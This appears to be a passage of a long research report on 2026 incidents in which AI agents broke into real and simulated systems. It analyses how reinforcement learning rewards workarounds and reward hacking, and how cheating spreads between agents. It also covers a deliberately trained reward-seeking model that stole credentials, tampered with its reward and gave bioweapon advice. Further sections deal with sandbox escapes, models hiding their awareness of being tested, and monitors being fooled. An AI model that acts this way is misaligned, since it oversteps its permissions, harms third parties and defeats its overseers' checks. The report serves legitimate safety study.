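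Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the system never labelled any code as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence that seeing cheating causes cheating than the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw, because most of the neighbours decided for themselves whether to cheat. For example, agents in later rounds had both more cheating neighbours and more failed attempts behind them. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

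Warnings reduced cheating, especially before a cheat had gained acceptance. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one honest agent's warning and two after a second warning. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. The board that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face attack did not label methods as accepted, although the agents could see which ones had worked.

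### Simulated obstacles and real sites

Vaid's agents worked on programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. Truffle Security and Irregular likewise placed a usable weakness next to the obstacle. Designs like these make the behaviour easier to study, but they also determine part of the result. A simple product shows how. Let *B* be the probability that a real task meets a barrier, *F* the probability that the agent then finds a weakness it can exploit, and *U* the probability that it uses the weakness. The rate of break-ins per task is

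*B* × *F* × *U*

A test such as Truffle Security's sets *B* to 1 and *F* close to 1, so it mainly measures *U*. If, hypothetically, an agent met a barrier in one of every 100 real tasks, found a weakness in one of every 50 barriers, and used half of the weaknesses it found, it would break in once in 10,000 tasks. In the experiment, the same agent would break in about 50% of the time.

*U* could also differ on a real site, where the honest way to complete the task may be slow rather than blocked. As in the re-enactments of real incidents, an agent that recognises it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it otherwise would.

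Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, encountered this problem in simulations of agents with high-stakes jobs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in a test, and in four of the other eight. That is too few runs to show whether suspicion changed its behaviour, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. The researchers also searched for scenarios that produced failures, often adjusting them to particular models. They warn that another model's low rate may mean only that they had not found a version of the scenario that makes it fail.

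Even small artificial details can affect an experiment's results. In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An experimenter who had tested only the experimenter-written cheats would have concluded that cheating spreads much less readily.

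## How training teaches models to look for workarounds

The experiments with impossible tasks changed the agents' situation, but each agent already had some tendency to cheat. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a likely source of that tendency, because it strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their own training for the origins of the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic has also deliberately trained a model to cheat to see what else it would learn.

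### From a lucky exploit to a habit

The process starts with a faulty environment. An environment is a training task together with its tools, files and scorer. Suppose a file the task depends on is missing, so every honest attempt fails. The model makes many attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. In one of them, it happens to look somewhere it shouldn't and finds the answer. The scorer rewards the correct answer, and training then makes everything the model did in that attempt, including the snooping, slightly more likely.

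A small example shows how fast this can go. Suppose the model tries the workaround in one attempt out of 1,000, the workaround always earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt earns it with probability *p*. The workaround's average advantage is then 1 − *p*. As a simplification, let an advantage of 1 double the odds of the workaround in each round of training. (The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) After *n* rounds, the odds are

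(1/999) × 2ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the workaround, faulty task (*p* = 0) | Attempts using the workaround, sound task (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.28% |

On the faulty task, a workaround that starts as an accident in one of every thousand attempts becomes the normal approach within 15 rounds. On the sound task it hardly becomes more common, because honest attempts score nearly as well. This calculation leaves out the agent's aversion to breaking rules, *c* in the small model of its choice. If the scorer doesn't detect the broken rule, training works against that aversion every time a workaround is rewarded.

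Real training is messier, but the general pattern has some support. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the same type, in which the log-odds of a behaviour grow with its advantage in reward. The researchers fitted the speed of learning to a single run, then used measurements from before RL to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Their examples were mild faults such as unnecessary formatting, so applying the equation to break-ins is an extrapolation.

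Training can reinforce a lucky exploit only if the model stumbles on it at least once. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, a trial run of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a few million attempts will probably include it. Very large training runs can therefore turn up exploits that a developer is unlikely to see in a trial run.

Training can also make a rare behaviour rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works and the agent should occasionally switch to a hammer. When the agent rarely needed to switch, RL kept rewarding the key and cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. A workaround could become rarer in the same way if the honest approach nearly always works.

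Agents also learn from rewards whether to stop and report a broken task. In the mathematical model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), how often an agent does a task in a given situation converges to how often people reward it there, so the agent eventually stops doing a task that is never rewarded. An agent that is never rewarded for reporting a broken task cannot learn from its rewards that it should.

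### OpenAI's review of its training runs

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour, examining both the models' chains of thought and their actions.

On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it could not open them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get to the internet by breaking into the package server, one of the few tools it could reach. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

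Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database file it couldn't reach left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, another agent needed the same file. This one did have web access, and when its searches failed, it used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for it there. This happened during ordinary training, two months before the break-in.

These agents were already looking for workarounds in May, but the episodes don't show how they had learned to do so. The attack on the server failed, and OpenAI does not report that any of the three attempts earned a reward.

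It does report rewards in other cases. One agent had to publish a post on a social media site inside its test environment, with an "updated" time of exactly noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator privileges, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received a positive reward. The agent that copied a hidden software library, mentioned at the start, was rewarded too. Its copy was identical to the original, so a scorer that looked only at the result would have found nothing wrong.

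The post is hard to judge because the instructions required a particular time, the agent delivered it, and nobody outside the environment was affected. OpenAI acknowledges that developers sometimes want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide during training which shortcuts to allow. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But at the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

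OpenAI found that various kinds of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in, agents probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often over the part of training that OpenAI charted.

In one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit spread to improvised channels such as the package server's message board.

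### What a rising rate can show

The rise in probing is consistent with rewards strengthening it, and OpenAI found individual cases in which they did. But this is a correlation from one run, and it could have other explanations. The rate of probing is the share of tasks that are broken multiplied by the chance that the agent probes when a task is broken. If less stable infrastructure raised the share of broken tasks from 2% to 4%, the rate would double without any change in the model.

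The model also becomes more skilled during training. An agent that finds more places to probe will probe more, even if it is just as averse to breaking rules. Detection could change too. OpenAI relied on the chain of thought, so a model that began to describe its plans more openly would be flagged more often. OpenAI also picked the run to chart only after the incident, when it already had reason to expect a rise.

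The model behind most of the attack had also trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It could have learned that the package server leads to the internet, as well as a general tendency to probe. Knowing about the package server would matter much less in another company's systems.

Two tests would separate these explanations. A developer could give early and late versions of the model the same set of broken tasks, which would hold the mix constant. Or it could train two copies and withhold the reward for probing from one. OpenAI's chart comes from neither test, so it makes the training explanation more likely but doesn't measure how much of the rise the rewards caused.

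### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts had mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt didn't mention one. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, then changed the training environments before continuing.

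The notes are a useful example because they are harmless and easy to spot. The model had learned to address somebody who might be judging its work, and it kept doing so where there was no such person. The case also shows why a developer might prefer a rollback to a penalty. A penalty applies only to the instances a scorer catches, and it may teach the model to avoid only the form that gets caught.

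By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid because this can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Such training would also make reading the chain of thought, as OpenAI did, a less reliable way to find out what the model had learned.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only once they were fixed. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

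A tenth may sound small, but a habit can grow even when most environments are sound. Suppose the workaround earns 1 more than an honest attempt in a faulty environment, and 0.05 less in a sound one because looking for it wastes effort. If a share *m* of environments is faulty and the model cannot tell which, the habit grows when

*m* > 0.05(1 − *m*)

This holds for any *m* above about 4.8%. A model that can tell them apart will instead learn to work honestly where that succeeds and cheat where it fails, and ordinary tests would miss the cheating. Some of the environments Anthropic flagged did not reward cheating, so its 10% can't be used directly in this formula.

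### A model trained on 80 faulty environments

To find out what training without these protections might produce, Anthropic trained a model from its large Opus class with RL in 80 real environments. In each environment, a model had already cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus and describes how it behaved in simulations based on the summer's incidents.

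In one simulation that drew on AISI's test, Hacker-Opus was told that its internet access was real and that no target outside the exercise was in scope. It described a third party's infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. In a re-creation of the Hugging Face incident, Hacker-Opus attacked its package manager, stole credentials, moved through the internal cluster, and tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and take over the grader.

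A third simulation gave Hacker-Opus notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked whether the site appeared real, concluded that it did, and attacked it to get the answer key. The notes included the ethical objection, so Hacker-Opus had not simply overlooked the harm.

Outside the cyber simulations, the model would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Its chain of thought focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. It appeared aligned in tests that lacked either a clear grader or a misaligned option that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it had goals such as preserving itself, sabotaging research or obtaining reward beyond the attempt it was working on. They warn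 that normal behavioural tests would hardly reveal that anything was wrong.

Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Anthropic also tested several of its public models and reported that none misbehaved to the same degree, though some may have misbehaved in milder ways.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint is good evidence that the extra training changed Hacker-Opus, but it is less clear whether the faulty environments or the additional RL itself caused the change. The ideal control would be the same checkpoint trained for equally long on 80 repaired environments. The public models provide a partial comparison because they went through extensive RL with better-checked environments, but their alignment training could also account for their restraint. Faulty environments were also a minority of the real training mix, whereas the experiment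 used only faulty ones.

A different objection is that no attack reached a real server, because another language model invented the result of every tool call. The simulation may let attacks succeed more often than real servers would. If a break-in takes five steps and each works 90% of the time in the simulation but 50% of the time in reality, the whole break-in succeeds 59% of the time in the simulation but only 3% in reality. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often Hacker-Opus would get into a real company.

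It is better evidence about willingness, but even there the result may not carry over to real systems. Hacker-Opus called its targets real, but it may not have believed this, and models' statements about what is simulated had already proved unreliable in AISI's test. The starting checkpoint faced the same permissive simulator and did not attack, so the set-up alone did not produce the behaviour. But RL may have taught Hacker-Opus to treat anything resembling a training task as a game. Real agents did attack real systems in July, however, so the behaviour is not limited to simulations.

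Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the incidents. The evidence supports this tentative conclusion.

### Does cheating spread to other misbehaviour?

Earlier studies had suggested that a model which learns to cheat may also behave worse in unrelated ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined this. Models that discovered reward hacks while learning coding tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere, according to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The wider misbehaviour is called "emergent" because nobody trained it directly. Golechha and colleagues report some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

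*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports a similar spread without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models to imitate examples of low-stakes cheating. The models then cheated in more complicated settings, such as hacking a chess game to win. Some also discussed subjugating humanity, or tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a model).

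Hacker-Opus showed nothing like that last behaviour, although its training rewarded more serious cheats. The studies differ in their models, training methods and tests, so the contrast doesn't refute either result. But it matters for predicting incidents, because a generally malicious model is dangerous everywhere, while a score-seeking model is dangerous mainly where it predicts that misconduct will earn a high score.

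Models can find loopholes without instructions or examples. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training language models on four games, each with a hidden weakness, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a test it marked itself. The models often learned to exploit the weakness without being told to.

Permitting the hack during training may limit the spread. In inoculation prompting, the instructions allow or request the hack, so using it no longer means defying the developer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this helps only partially and can still have undesirable effects.

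### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking, which is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader usually behaves like one that tries to do what its developer intends. The two behave differently only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developer intends. The researchers created such conflicts by changing what a model believed.

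Researchers trained two copies of the same checkpoint, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies then took a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turns out to be impossible without it.

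| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. The late model's honesty depended heavily on its belief about what would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a similar result from a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

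Both checkpoints took the same test, so a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the difference between them, as it could in OpenAI's chart of probing. The researchers also checked whether the model had simply become more obedient to everyone. On 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences tended to influence the model more as RL progressed, while the way it resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

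The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the rates don't describe the public model. At the early checkpoint, the invented documents also lowered the rate of promise-breaking whichever party they favoured, perhaps because they raised the subject of honesty. At the late checkpoint, documents in which the grader rewarded completion left the rate close to its level without documents, and the model may already have treated completion as the goal.

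Training a model to cheat increased the effect too. The copy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted much less, though it had apparently learned the cheating less thoroughly.

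The result may not apply to every model. In December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after RL, which allowed a kind of check that outsiders cannot make on o3. The project was small and done during a course, but its result counts against the idea that any RL at all produces reward-seeking.

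### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that training on varied environments weakens narrow tricks, which work in one environment and fail in the next, but favours any strategy that works everywhere. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, so variety may not teach a model to do the work as intended.

Training across many environments can favor reasoning about the grader over narrow tricks. As a simplified example, suppose that a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as likely as reasoning about the grader, which works in all of them, and that training doubles a strategy's weight after every ten rounds in which it earns reward. With 100 rounds in a single environment, both weights double ten times, so the trick stays 100 times as likely. With ten rounds in each of ten environments,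 each trick's weight doubles once, while the weight of reasoning about the grader still doubles ten times. Its weight grows by a factor of 1,024 and each trick's by a factor of 2, so it ends up about five times as likely as the trick in each environment.

Measurements from real training could test such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL.

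Doing the task honestly works across environments, as reasoning about the grader does, so training on varied environments should favour both. Which one it favours more depends on how often the environments reward something other than honest work, which is another reason a modest share of faulty environments could matter.

Training could produce motives other than reward-seeking or honesty. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, because any motive that leads to the rewarded behaviour gets the same reinforcement.

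### Three dispositions and what they predict

Training that rewards workarounds could give a model any of at least three dispositions. The model might try to finish its task regardless of the consequences. It might be reward-seeking, and pursue the task only as a way to get a high score. Or it might have learned general habits of persistence, such as trying another route after every error message, without pursuing any further goal. All three can produce the same actions during training but lead to different actions in other conditions.

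| Situation | Finishing at any cost | Reward-seeking | Habits of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer; a workaround would complete the task | uses it | has no particular reason to | tends to use it |
| A scorer is present; a trick would fool it but leave the task undone | has no reason to | uses it | depends on whether the trick resembles what worked in training |
| The agent may stop without penalty | carries on | stops if carrying on offers no better score | carries on at first, but a clear cue may interrupt it |

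A reward-seeking agent's behaviour is hardest to predict when there is no scorer. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then ties the behaviour to the developer's intentions, because the approval the agent was pursuing no longer exists. The agent might behave well, as Hacker-Opus did, or do careless work that nobody will check. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* adds that a model may have learned to act aligned because the grader rewards it, and that it might stop when there is no clear grader.

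An agent's belief that it is being scored matters more than whether it actually is. Mythos Preview wrote to reviewers that weren't there, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist. An assistant working for a customer could likewise imagine that somebody is grading it, especially on a coding task that looks like the ones it trained on. So when an agent uses a workaround in ordinary use, the absence of a scorer doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

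The Hugging Face agents fit the middle row of the table best, because an agent devoted to the task itself would have gained nothing by making a flag it already had look legitimate. Their sacrifices for one another fit less well, since Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a pure reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions.

In the gym booking, nothing was scoring the agent, and the workaround gave the customer what he wanted. A drive to finish no matter what would predict that, and so would persistence. Anthropic's research model is evidence against the first explanation, because it gave up within a few turns once its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty. Persistence could also work through something like the "desperate" signal that rose in Claude as its attempts failed. Repeated failure would then trigger workarounds even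 when nothing is scoring the agent.

No theory yet predicts which disposition a particular training process will produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of an environment drove what the agents carried over. If that holds for language models, the prominent features of their training, such as test results, error messages and mentions of a reviewer, are most likely to trigger workarounds later.

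## How often it happens

An agent will break into something only when it meets an obstacle and finds a way past it, even if it has a strong tendency to use workarounds. Published figures for how often agents do this range from one run in five to about one transcript in 70 million. Much of the difference comes from the denominator, which is the number of runs or transcripts searched for incidents.

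### Four in 100,000 or one in five

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, a rate of about 4 in 100,000. In AISI's test with open internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates are not comparable, because the first counts only break-ins to real organisations' systems and the second counts unsanctioned actions.

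Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the rules, whether or not it worked. The most serious attempts in AISI's test failed, so AISI's count could be close to zero under Anthropic's criterion.

The denominators also differ. Anthropic's covers several models and many exercises, and an agent that solved its task quickly had no reason to look further. AISI's covers only the model most prone to this behaviour, working on a hard challenge with a deliberately open connection. Across all seven models AISI tested, 10 of 122 runs (8%) went out of scope. Among the other six models, 1 of 79 runs (1.3%) did.

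Anthropic's average also hides large differences between exercises. Four of its six runs came from the one evaluation whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. If Anthropic had run that evaluation 20 times (a hypothetical number), that evaluation's rate would be 20%, about the same as AISI's, and the overall average would still be 4 in 100,000.

### The scan of 481 million transcripts

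Anthropic's July review relied on a quick search by an AI agent, which missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. A later, wider scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts from Anthropic's security research team, evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and other sources.

The scan's first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as severe.

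| Denominator | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in the July review | 6 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage | 7 | 8 in 10 million |
| 481 million transcripts in the whole scan | 7 | 1.5 in 100 million |

The last two rows describe the same seven runs. The 481 million transcripts include logs from subagents, which a main agent starts to help with a task, so one task can produce several transcripts. Many of the other transcripts come from tasks that involved no hacking. Including such transcripts lowers the rate but doesn't make any agent safer.

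These counts are minimums. The first filter drops any transcript without signs of internet access, and the second stage depends on a model's judgement. One of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated. The scan looked only for severe cases, so its total of four leaves out the milder ones Anthropic published in October.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. If it catches each incident independently with probability *d*, it finds all four with probability *d*⁴. A scan that misses half of all incidents would find all four only 6% of the time, so the scan is unlikely to be that poor. But a scan that catches 70% would still find all four 24% of the time, so four incidents are too few to tell a fairly good scan from an excellent one.

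Monitors can also miss what an agent hides. *Progress Report* (METR, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately.

### Rare behaviour over many runs

The formula for repeated tries at a CAPTCHA also applies to break-ins. If each run independently has a probability *q* of a break-in, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is

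1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 6 in 141,006, the July rate, this gives:

| Runs | Chance of at least one break-in | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 43 |

A tester who runs 1,000 exercises will probably see no break-ins, while a developer that runs a million should expect dozens. Real runs are not fully independent, because a faulty exercise tends to produce several incidents at once, as the coincidence of names did. This clustering makes the chance of seeing no incidents higher than the formula gives.

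By the same formula, if an agent does nothing wrong in *n* runs, its incident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no incidents. A thousand clean runs are consistent with a rate of 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 4 in 100,000 would take about 70,000 clean runs, all under conditions like those in which the agent will work.

### Monitoring and weakened sandboxes

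Milder behaviour is common enough for developers to count. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent produces one at every step, so the rate per task can be much higher. At a rate of exactly 0.01% per completion, about 5% of 500-step tasks would contain at least one lapse if lapses were independent, but only 0.1% would if they came in bursts of 50. Bursts seem more likely for serious misbehaviour, since Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions to open its PyPI account.

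In another test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them. The Mythos 5.2 result also matters to the general public because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

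A rate of 39% in a weakened sandbox is compatible with a rate far below 1% in ordinary monitoring, because the model always has a way out of the weakened sandbox, whereas most monitored completions involve no barrier. The figures for Mythos 5 alone vary widely.

| Setting | What counted | Rate for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated CTF with no permitted solution | a severely harmful action | 82% of runs |
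| AISI's simulated security exercises | trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of runs |
| Anthropic's simulated programming and data tasks | trying to get out of the sandbox | 59% of runs |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | using outside credentials or files | 39% of scenarios |
| AISI's test on the live internet | any unsanctioned action | 21% of runs |
| Reinforcement learning | a reckless, dishonest or destructive act, excused because the setting was simulated | 0.025% of training episodes |

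The training figure also depends on which tasks are counted. Anthropic found this behaviour mainly in a group of tasks that involved operating mock websites and applications, where the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. Some tasks were faulty and had no intended solution, and the model responded by guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts or bypassing logins. Because the sites were mock-ups, nobody outside was harmed.

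None of these rates describes Mythos 5 in general, so someone deciding whether to let an agent book travel needs a rate measured on booking travel.

### Whether newer models do it less

Recent Claude models generally score better than Mythos 5, but comparisons with other older models give mixed results. In Anthropic's simulated programming and data tasks, Opus 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 56% of runs, far more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But in the simulated capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs, less often than either of those models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in that exercise, at 12%.

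The size of an improvement also depends on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* compares destructive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on two tests. In an evaluation set in a production environment, the failure rate fell from 8.2% for Opus 4.6 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview, a tenfold improvement. When Anthropic had the models continue edited transcripts of coding sessions, the rate fell by only about half, from 40–48% to 18–25%.

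The improvement did not last. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, reasoned in a more biased way in Anthropic's tests, averaging about 4 on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 2.4 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic partly attributes this to its choice of which version to release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and it released the version trained without them because its staff found that version much more usable.

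Anthropic now considers this a mistake. Its alignment tests had detected the difference between the two versions, but the difference looked no larger than the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. The tests also rated the released version about as highly as Mythos Preview. A developer can therefore measure reassuring rates on all its tests for a model that later turns out to be unusually reckless.

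OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated security exercises. AISI also searched its ordinary cyber evaluations for cheating and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that training methods matter a great deal, which fits the case of the two versions of Mythos 5.

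The number of incidents can rise even when the rate per task falls. In the weakened sandbox, the rate fell from 39% to 3.1%, roughly a thirteenfold drop. If the rate fell by the same factor in ordinary use while the number of tasks grew twentyfold, incidents would still increase by more than half.

### Other developers and outside counts

The number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how hard it searched. The Next Web says almost no other developer could carry out a scan like Anthropic's, and mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. It also reports that researchers found OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Anthropic's longer list of incidents is therefore poor evidence that Claude misbehaves more than other companies' models.

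For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to have done so. Its evidence included public documents, incidents that the companies reported privately and cheating in METR's own tests. METR gave little weight to artificial tests of models' tendencies. The report is good evidence that the behaviour occurs at several developers, but a rate cannot be calculated from a collection of incidents without the total number of tasks the agents attempted.

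Public databases have the same limitation, and they also depend on publicity. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, is based on news articles. An AI system wrote the summary for its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry records break-ins at three organisations as one incident, while Anthropic counts the same events as three incidents and six runs, so a total from the monitor cannot be compared directly with one from a developer.

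The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and relies heavily on the press, which favours dramatic cases and well-known companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts incidents that people share online. Its count can include cases that no journalist covers, but only if a user notices something odd and posts about it.

A simple product shows how much such counts can miss. If agents carry out *N* tasks, misbehave in a share *q* of them, someone notices a share *v* of the cases, and people publish a share *z* of those they notice, the public count is

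*N* × *q* × *v* × *z*

If agents carried out 10 million tasks and misbehaved in one of every 10,000, there would be 1,000 cases. If people noticed 5% of those and published a tenth of what they noticed, the public count would be five. That count would double if twice as many people used agents, or if news of the Hugging Face break-in made users twice as likely to publish the cases they noticed, even with no change in how often agents misbehaved.

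People seem to notice only a small share of incidents. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip sent to them until Anthropic told them. These victims had security staff or official records to check, and a gym member has neither.

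### When models suspect a test

Test rates are also a reliable guide to real-world use only if an agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

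A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is. It can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

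A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower the measured rate. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. A model that suspects a test would then look safer than it is. In Anthropic's simulated CTF, however, models took severely harmful actions only when they had reasoned that something in the scenario was fake. Such a test could make a model look more dangerous than it is, provided that the model can recognise a real victim, which Mythos 5 often failed to do.

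These results are compatible because a model that thinks somebody is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its targets are fictional may see no reason to hold back. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 rarely mentioned alignment tests but often dismissed its surroundings as a simulation.

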